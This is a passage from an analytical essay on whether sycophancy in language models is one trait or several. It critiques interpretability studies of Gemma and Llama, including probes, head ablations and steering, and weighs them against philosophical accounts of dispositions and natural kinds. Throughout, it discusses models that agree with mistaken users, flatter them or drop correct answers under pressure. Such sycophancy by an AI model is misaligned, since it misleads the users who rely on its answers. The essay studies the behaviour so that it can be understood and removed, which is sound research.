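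The same problem affects their claim that Gemma's default state is conflict-avoiding. With the balanced character, the activations were closest to those of the conflict-avoiding mode in 84.7 percent of situations. But one of the three modes has to be the closest, and it may have been the conflict-avoiding one only because its description changed the activations least.

The researchers tried to rule out an effect of the character descriptions by writing 80 new scenarios without them, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. In the warmth scenarios, a vulnerable person sought reassurance; in the approval scenarios, agreement could bring a promotion or other social reward; and in the conflict avoidance scenarios, a hostile person threatened retaliation. New probes trained on these scenarios distinguished the three modes with 96.7 percent accuracy (58 out of 60) at layer 18.

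This shows that the separation doesn't require the character descriptions. But each mode now came with its own kind of scenario, so the result doesn't establish that the model agrees for three different reasons. A probe could succeed by distinguishing upset people from hostile ones, and any competent language model should represent that difference whether or not it agrees with them.

A probe that worked in both settings would be better evidence of a common representation. When the researchers applied the original probe to the new scenarios, its accuracy at layer 18 was only 35 percent, close to the 33 percent expected by chance. After they corrected for a general shift in the activations, accuracy rose to 58.3 percent at layer 18 and 81.7 percent at layer 22, but it was no higher than 65 percent in the later layers they tested. So the descriptions and the scenarios have something in common,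 which could be a mode of agreeing or just a theme, such as anxiety or ambition, that occurs in both.

### Shared heads and small effects

The abstract of *Gotta Catch them all* says that the three modes rely on distinct attention circuitry, but the paper's results show that they use largely the same heads. Jain and colleagues ablated each of the 96 heads in six of the model's layers. For 26 of them, ablation disrupted the warmth mode at least one and a half times as much as the other two. They found no heads that were specific in this way to seeking approval or avoiding conflict.

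Even the most important heads had small effects. In the warmth mode, ablating ten of them together had 4.4 percent of the effect of removing a whole layer's output, and in the other two modes it had less than 2 percent.

The researchers also tested pairs of heads in the warmth mode, and classified two heads as backups for each other when ablating both did less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. But ablating two real backups, like those in GPT-2 small, should do more damage than that sum.

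Ablating one pair of heads together caused 1.74 times as much disruption as the sum of their separate effects. Their contributions could still simply add, because for small changes the disruption measure grows roughly with the square of the change. If two heads contribute equally in the same direction, ablating both doubles the change and causes about four times the disruption of ablating one, which is twice the sum. Neither pattern is good evidence that the warmth mode has two whole bases.

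The directions also have a lot in common. Compared with the balanced character, all three modes changed the activations partly in the same way, and this shared change accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in those changes. At layer 18, the average change for warmth had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with that for conflict avoidance and 0.75 with that for approval. The modes differed mainly in directions that accounted for less of the variation.

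To find out whether the model needs the directions associated with each mode, Jain and colleagues removed them from the activations at one layer. They measured how much this changed the probabilities for the first piece of text in the reply, and calculated

necessity = (*D* − *R*)/(*F* − *R*),

where *D* is the change from removing the mode's directions, *R* the change from removing random directions, and *F* the change from removing the layer's whole output. A score of 1 would mean that removing the directions was as disruptive as removing everything, and a score of 0 that it was no more disruptive than removing random directions. The highest score for any mode was below 0.07.

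This counts against the idea that each mode depends on its own directions at that layer. But removing those directions could still change behaviour by 7 percent or more by another measure. Removing a layer's whole output is an extreme standard, and the first piece of text may indicate little about whether the reply will be sycophantic.

The small effect could also be explained without a second mechanism. The researchers removed the directions only from the last position in the prompt, so later layers could still use the character description. The model may have recovered by reusing that same instruction rather than by switching to another basis of sycophancy.

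Adding a mode's directions to a run with the balanced character gave more positive results. On average, eight directions reproduced 98 percent of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86 percent of the shift towards warmth and 40 percent of the shift towards conflict avoidance. The results for warmth and conflict avoidance varied so much between situations that their averages mean little. The approval-seeking result is more reliable, and suggests that a small set of directions can produce most of the effect of that character's description.

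### How far the evidence goes

None of these studies meets the standard of evidence for plural realisation, though for different reasons.

| Study | What it compared | Both mechanisms at work on one input? | Each enough without the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | different behaviours | possible, since a reply can both agree and praise | does not apply to one behaviour |
| Baez and colleagues | giving in on facts and on opinions | not tested | not tested |
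| Chen and colleagues | the same change of answer after different challenges | some heads opposed each other when both challenges were present | not tested |
| Jain and colleagues | agreement by different characters | not tested, since each prompt described one character | not tested |

Vennemeyer and colleagues make a good case that agreement and praise are separable, but that doesn't settle whether sycophancy should count as several traits. Jain and colleagues studied a behaviour that could have shown one disposition having several causal bases, but they tested only one model, and their results fit a single mechanism for playing a character at least as well as three mechanisms for agreeing. No independent group seems to have repeated their experiment. Baez and colleagues ran a related study, but they compared different kinds of sycophancy in different models.

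Chen's experiment is a more promising place to look. After the researchers replaced the outputs of the four main heads in Llama, the model still gave the user's wrong answer in 13.5 percent of cases, and replacing more of the early heads made little further difference. Something else must have carried the suggestion in those cases. For instance, the later heads that select an answer might have taken it directly from the user's message.

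Researchers could identify this second route and block it on the same questions while leaving the four heads alone. If the model still gave the user's answer, but stopped doing so when they blocked both routes, those questions would be an example of one sycophantic behaviour with two bases. The researchers would also have to rule out that the second route was only a backup.

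## What would make it one trait

If researchers found two mechanisms for sycophantic agreement in one model, each sufficient on its own, they would still have to decide whether the model has one trait with two bases or two traits that look alike. Philosophers have given at least five answers to this kind of question, and three examples show where the answers conflict.

In Paterson's vial, either poison alone would kill. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it needs both the pathway for the size of the sum and the pathway for its final digit. The remaining example is a model that agrees with mistaken users out of warmth in some conversations and to win approval or avoid conflict in others. This example is hypothetical, because no experiment has shown that a model has a separate mechanism for each motive. "Motive" here is only a label for a mechanism.

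### One pattern of triggers and manifestations

*Three theses about dispositions* argues that a disposition is distinct from its basis. Philosophers who agree often treat the disposition as a second-order property, such as the property of having some property that causes death. *On the Nature of Dispositions*, a 2003 doctoral dissertation, defends a version of this view in which the underlying property may itself be dispositional.

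On this view, the number of bases doesn't affect the number of dispositions. The vial has one deadliness, and Claude has one ability to add 36 and 59. The model with several motives has one disposition to agree with mistaken users, as long as we describe the trigger and the manifestation without mentioning motives.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, objects that a second-order property is only a list. If the only properties that kill are containing DEATH1 and containing DEATH2, then having some property that kills is just containing DEATH1 or DEATH2, and covering two very different things with one phrase doesn't make them alike.

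A defender can reply that, in other possible cases, something could satisfy the list without having the second-order property. If human bodies had been immune to DEATH1, a vial of DEATH1 would still have contained DEATH1 or DEATH2, but it would not have been deadly. Kim could answer that science is about the actual world, with its actual poisons and bodies. He also grants that the items on such a list share a pattern of causes and effects. He denies only that this pattern is intrinsic to them, or that it is enough to make a scientific kind, a class whose members are alike enough to support general laws.

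Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, relies on patterns even more heavily. He argues that having an attitude, such as a belief or a preference, mainly means having dispositions that match a stereotype closely enough. A stereotype is the cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic of that attitude. He thinks personality traits work the same way. The stereotypical extravert enjoys parties, talks a lot and takes the lead in company, and anyone disposed to do enough of this is an extravert, whatever internal causes produce those dispositions.

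Schwitzgebel supports this with two thought experiments. In the first, Andi's brain contains whatever inner state a rival theory identifies with the belief that giraffes are born six feet tall. But she would guess three feet if someone asked her, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her six. He denies that she has the belief. In the second, visitors from Beta Hydri trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more of it, and feel pleased when they succeed. He thinks they value molybdenum over gold even if they are made entirely of balsa wood. The second-order view doesn't go that far, because it requires some basis for the disposition.

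Schwitzgebel's patterns include experiences, which makes them hard to apply to language models. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's traits by its behaviour alone. Each measure turns a set of prompts and responses into a score, such as the percentage of truthful answers, and the trait is that score. Two models with the same sycophancy score would then have the same trait, even if one flattered poets and the other endorsed users' political opinions. To tell them apart, researchers would need a measure that scored poetry and politics separately.

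Ward and colleagues also study intentions without looking inside a model. They count an outcome as intended if the model changes its response once something else has guaranteed that outcome. For instance, if GPT-4 tells a user with a heart attack to call an ambulance, but recommends aspirin when an ambulance is already on its way, it intended the user to call one.

Researchers could look for motives in the same way. Suppose a model endorses a manager's misleading report. If it stops when the prompt guarantees the manager's approval, it was probably agreeing to win approval. If it stops only when the manager has no power to retaliate, it was probably avoiding conflict. These differences belong to the pattern, so Schwitzgebel could accept them as a reason to count several traits. He also allows in-between cases and overlapping stereotypes, so a model could be clearly sycophantic but only partly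 approval-seeking. If the motives never led to different behavior under any circumstances, he would have no reason to count more than one trait.

Critics of accounts that define a trait by its pattern object that a pattern cannot explain itself. If being sycophantic is just tending to agree and flatter, a model's sycophancy doesn't explain why it agreed. But someone who defines a trait this way can still say that a mechanism explains the pattern. Schwitzgebel claims only that having the trait does not consist in having the mechanism. He defends this by pointing out that we ascribe attitudes to predict, praise and blame, and for these purposes we care most about how someone acts and reacts.

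### Jade and generalisation

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Kim asks how this affects the generalisation that jade is green. Suppose geologists checked their records and found that all the millions of green samples had been jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none about nephrite. The samples would not support the generalisation about jade in the usual way, where each green sample gives us more reason to expect the next one to be green.

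Without a restriction like this, generalisations would be too easy to confirm. Sightings of black ravens would support the claim that everything that is either a raven or a swan is black, which implies that all swans are black.

Kim draws a similar conclusion about pain. If different mechanisms produce pain in humans and Martians, a finding that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious is no reason to expect the same of Martians. Scientific kinds group things by their causal powers, and on his view each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the mechanism behind it. So pain divides into as many kinds as it has mechanisms. People can keep the concept of pain, as they keep the concept of jade, but it doesn't pick out a single kind in nature.

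By this standard, the vial has two kinds of deadliness. Experiments with DEATH1 might show how fast it kills and which antidote works, but the findings would not carry over to DEATH2. If both chemicals blocked the same receptor, more of the findings would carry over, and the case for two kinds would be weaker.

Claude's ability to add is harder to classify. Every sum needs both pathways, so the ability doesn't divide into addition by size and addition by final digit. But the final-digit pathway has separate entries for different pairs of digits. A fault in the entry for 6 and 9 should affect both 36 + 59 and 46 + 29, but not 34 + 52. Success on some sums is therefore limited evidence of success on others, and Kim's test, applied strictly, might divide the ability into many small ones.

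Sycophantic agreement would be as many kinds as it has mechanisms, however similar the replies looked.

Kim argues that a kind doesn't fail this test just because it can be divided into subgroups, as every kind can. African and non-African emeralds, he says, are similar in the ways that matter, while jadeite and nephrite are not. This seems right, but it means researchers need to know something about the mechanisms before they can tell which generalisations are safe.

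McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's conclusion that multiple realisation disqualifies psychological kinds from science. Trained networks give another reason to doubt it. Training rewards an answer regardless of which mechanism produced it, so two different mechanisms may behave alike in every situation that training covered. Generalising from one to the other would then work despite their internal differences. In Kim's defence, the mechanisms may agree only in those situations. In the small network that added modulo 113, memorisation and rotation gave the same answers to the training sums, but only rotation gave the right answers to the rest.

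Kim also accepts that individuals might differ so much that hardly any two share a mechanism. Each would still have its own explanation, but looking for general explanations would not be worthwhile. Separately trained models could turn out to differ this much.

### The jade test with invented figures

Kim's argument applies in practice to anyone who edits a model to remove a trait. In a hypothetical example, a model agrees with mistaken users through mechanism A, mechanism B or both, and either is enough whenever it is active. Researchers test the model on 1,000 prompts about health, and users later send it 1,000 prompts about law.

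| | Health prompts (tested) | Law prompts (untested) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A active | 700 | 100 |
| Only B active | 50 | 600 |
| Both active | 50 | 100 |
| Neither active | 200 | 200 |
| Agreement before the edit | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement after removing A | 10% | 70% |

When the researchers remove A, agreement on the health prompts falls from 80 to 10 percent. If they assume the trait has one basis, they will probably conclude that the edit removes seven eighths of the trait everywhere. They will then predict the same fall on the law prompts, but agreement there falls only to 70 percent.

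The drop in agreement equals the share of prompts on which only A was active, which is 70 percent for health and 10 percent for law. It doesn't show how often B will be active elsewhere, just as a jade collection that happens to be nearly all jadeite doesn't show how common nephrite, the other kind of jade, is in other collections.

The edited model still agrees on 10 percent of the health prompts, so either a second mechanism is responsible or the researchers failed to remove all of A. If they also removed B and agreement fell to zero, they would know that B had produced the rest. But if the health prompts had included none of the 100 that activate B, agreement would have fallen to zero after the first edit, and no further test on those prompts would have revealed B.

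A prediction can still hold when a disposition has two bases. If the later prompts had been a random sample of the same health questions, agreement would have fallen to about 10 percent on them too. The risk comes from a change in the mix of active mechanisms, so it is greatest when people use a model for something its testers didn't try.

### One word for several properties

Heil's view that one imprecise word can cover a range of similar properties applies across objects as well as within the vial. A rubber band and a metal rod are both elastic, but on this view their elasticities are different properties that resemble each other, so elasticity is not a single disposition with different bases in different objects.

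On this view, the vial has two similar properties, both of which we call deadliness. Claude has one ability to add, since neither pathway can add alone, but a network that adds by rotation has a different ability with the same name. Agreeing out of warmth and agreeing to avoid conflict would be different dispositions, similar enough for most people to call both sycophancy.

A word for a disposition sometimes refers to different dispositions in different contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "poisonous", which refers to one disposition when we are talking about people and another when we are talking about dogs. But it adds that we should hold the context fixed before counting dispositions. If we consider only ordinary human drinkers, the vial still contains two poisons, each sufficient on its own, so this kind of ambiguity doesn't explain why there are two.

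A more serious problem for Heil is to say what makes the various properties similar. If they are similar because they all lead to breaking, or all lead to agreement, then the objects seem to share a pattern after all, and "fragile" or "sycophantic" could be a name for that pattern. Heil can reply that resemblance doesn't require a further shared property. Orange is more like red than blue is, and we don't need a further colour to explain this. His view also fits predictions that come in degrees, because the more alike two mechanisms are, the more we can learn about one from the other.

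Paterson is sympathetic to Heil's view but warns against adopting only part of it. Anyone who divides the vial's deadliness in two to avoid giving it two bases should also divide fragility, because the fragility of the pane of glass and that of the shellac record have different bases.

The warning applies equally to models. The attention heads that made Llama abandon a correct answer were partly different depending on whether the user suggested another answer or merely objected. A researcher might conclude that Llama has two kinds of sycophancy. By the same standard, two models that respond to a suggested answer through different mechanisms have different kinds of sycophancy. If ten models had two mechanisms each, all different, there would be 20 traits among them, and a benchmark that ranked the models by sycophancy would be grouping all 20 under one name.

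Paterson argues that the wish to avoid multiple bases can't justify dividing dispositions finely within objects but not between them, because it applies in both cases. He doesn't rule out fine divisions, and someone might have an independent reason for treating the two cases differently. For example, an engineer repairing one model needs to distinguish its mechanisms, while a customer choosing among ten models needs a common measure.

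### Broader mechanisms and deep learning

Another strategy is to describe the mechanisms so broadly that two of them count as one. Philosophers have argued about this mainly in the case of minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, the thesis of that name is that a psychological kind such as pain could be realised by brain states in mammals, electronic states in suitably programmed computers, and states of green slime in extraterrestrials.

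In 1999, Bechtel and Mundale argued that different animals may share the same brain states, because neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by their function. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that this argument extends to artificial networks only if we define a brain area by its function alone. The prefrontal cortex would then be whatever carries out executive function (roughly, the planning and control of other mental processes), and a silicon circuit could qualify. Executive function would always have the same basis, but only because that basis could take many physical forms. The small networks that add on circles raise the same issue, since the one abstract algorithm McCracken and colleagues describe can still have several implementations.

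McGrath and Russin think deep neural networks are the most plausible artificial realisations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. They add that it would take more technical and philosophical work to show that a particular network realises a particular human capacity. They ask whether brains and networks can share a capacity, so a positive answer would not show that any one network has two bases for it.

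McGrath and Russin also argue that multiple realisation doesn't show that we can study the mind without studying the brain. Together with some plausible premises, it implies that psychological kinds are not identical to kinds of brain state. Many philosophers and psychologists have inferred from this that they can ignore the brain, which would make research on mechanisms seem pointless. McGrath and Russin use chess to show why this doesn't follow. A pawn can be a piece of plastic, a coconut or an icon on a screen, so people who know the rules can ignore what it is made of. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game would learn a lot from noticing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape.

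Even if sycophancy is one trait because of its pattern of behaviour, researchers don't know the whole pattern in advance, and the mechanisms are evidence about it. When they find that one set of attention heads responds to a suggested answer and another to a bare objection, they have a reason to test the two situations separately, and may find differences in behaviour that an average score would hide.

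### Properties that stay together

Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He called these clusters homeostatic, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. A member of the kind need not have every property in the cluster.

Diseases are a good example. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, de Canson argues that the mechanism underlying a disease explains why its symptoms, biological signs, prognosis and response to treatment go together. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) applies a similar account to psychiatry but doesn't require a single underlying cause. Several mechanisms may reinforce one another, and a disorder may have typical cases and marginal ones.

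In a language model, the cluster might consist of agreeing with mistaken users, praising users too much and giving in when they object. One possible cause is training that rewarded all of these behaviours. Another is a shared control point, a part of the network that influences all of them.

Shared training may explain why the behaviours arose together, but it may not keep them together, because training is over by the time people use the model. Further training could remove the praise and leave the agreement. A shared control point would still be in the weights, and altering it should change all the behaviours at once. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that they could steer agreement while hardly affecting praise, which is evidence against a strong control point for those two behaviours, at least among the directions they steered. Different motives for agreement might still share a control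 point, perhaps in later layers that turn any of those motives into a reply.

A behaviour can also sustain itself during a conversation. Ward and colleagues call a trait reflective if it mirrors what the model did earlier in the conversation, and they found that truthfulness and harmfulness could be reflective in some contexts. If sycophancy works the same way, a model that agrees once out of warmth may be more likely to agree again when the user becomes hostile. The earlier replies would then help make different kinds of sycophancy occur together, even though no single part of the network controlled all the motives behind them.

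On Boyd's account, the vial is less unified. Someone put the two poisons in the same container, but nothing generally makes them occur together, and their effects may have nothing in common except death. If both blocked the same receptor, that would be a reason to treat them as one kind of poison. Claude's two pathways are more closely connected, because later layers combine their results whenever the model adds. The connection is only partial, since the final-digit pathway also helps predict the years of academic citations.

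The main difficulty is deciding which cause matters. In one model, the three motives could come from the same training and share a final stage, but have partly separate mechanisms. A researcher would count one kind by emphasising the training or the final stage, and three by emphasising the separate mechanisms. De Canson considers two philosophical objections to the homeostatic account and concludes that they should not deter us from applying it to diseases, but a researcher who finds several causes at once still needs a way to choose between them.

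### Purposes and boundaries

Carl Craver argues that we can't make this choice by looking at the mechanisms alone. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), he holds that conventional elements, such as the interests of the people doing the classifying, partly but unavoidably determine which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. He therefore doubts that Boyd's account provides an objective way to decide which kinds a science should recognise.

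Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, examines the common assumption in cognitive neuroscience that a supposed kind should be split if each of its instances turns out to have two or more distinct realisers. Memory is the standard example. Studies of patients such as Henry Molaison showed that some brain structures support the conscious recall of facts and events, while others support other forms of memory. Craver explores the limits of the inference by comparing the split between declarative and procedural memory (roughly, remembering facts and remembering how to do things) with a superficially similar argument that the self is an illusion.

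Claude's two pathways for addition suggest one such limit. They are distinct mechanisms, but it would be strange to conclude that Claude has two abilities to add, since neither pathway can add by itself. The forms of memory are better candidates for splitting because they differ in function as well as mechanism.

The boundaries of Claude's pathways also depend on what someone wants to explain. The layers that combine their results could belong to both pathways or to neither. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the model's sums can treat everything from the numbers to the answer as one mechanism, but someone investigating why its last digits are often wrong needs to separate the pathways.

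The same is true of the other examples. One warning label is enough for the vial, but a doctor who has an antidote only to DEATH1 must treat the contents as two poisons. Someone deciding whether to ask a sycophantic model for advice may not care why it agrees with people, but an engineer trying to stop the sycophancy does.

Critics may worry that this makes the number of traits arbitrary, but Craver says only that convention is part of the answer. People can choose which question to ask about a mechanism, but the answer depends on how the mechanism works. If a doctor asks whether an antidote to DEATH1 will save an ordinary drinker, the answer is no, whatever anyone's purposes are. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* takes a firmer line than Craver, holding that disorders are objective features of the causal structure of the mind and brain.

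### Where the verdicts differ

Schwitzgebel developed his account for minds, so applying it to the vial stretches it somewhat. With that allowance, the accounts give these verdicts:

| Account | Vial | 36 + 59 | Agreement from different motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order property | one disposition | one ability | one, if the trigger and manifestation leave out the motive |
| Schwitzgebel | one | one | one or several, depending on how far the patterns diverge |
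| Kim | two kinds | one, or many small ones | one for each mechanism |
| Heil | two similar properties | one | several similar properties |
| Boyd | two, unless the poisons share a process | one, loosely connected | one, if something keeps the behaviours together |
| Craver | depends on the purpose | depends on the purpose | depends on the purpose |

None of the accounts requires us to count two abilities for 36 + 59, because neither pathway is a complete basis for the ability by itself. The accounts differ on whether "deadly" names a single property in the vial example, which matters mainly when someone wants to generalise from one poison to the other.

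The verdicts on sycophantic agreement vary more, partly because the relevant facts aren't known. To establish some of them, researchers could find a mechanism that makes a model agree with distressed users, disable it, and test the model on ambitious and hostile users as well. If agreement fell equally with all three groups, generalising across them would be safer by Kim's standard, and the mechanism would be a candidate for Boyd's shared control point. If agreement fell only with distressed users, Kim and Heil would have better reason to count several kinds. Someone who holds the second-order view could still count one disposition, since the unedited model agrees with all three groups.

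Kim is relevant to people who want to remove a trait, even if they prefer to define it by its pattern. He considers an engineer designing a system with certain psychological states. For each state, the engineer needs a physical condition that is necessary and sufficient for it in that system, because a merely sufficient condition would let them produce the state but not prevent it. Kim allows that a system may have alternative mechanisms for one state, in which case the necessary and sufficient condition is that at least one of them is active. Someone who knows only about DEATH1 can make a deadly vial, but to make Paterson's vial safe they would also have to know about DEATH2.
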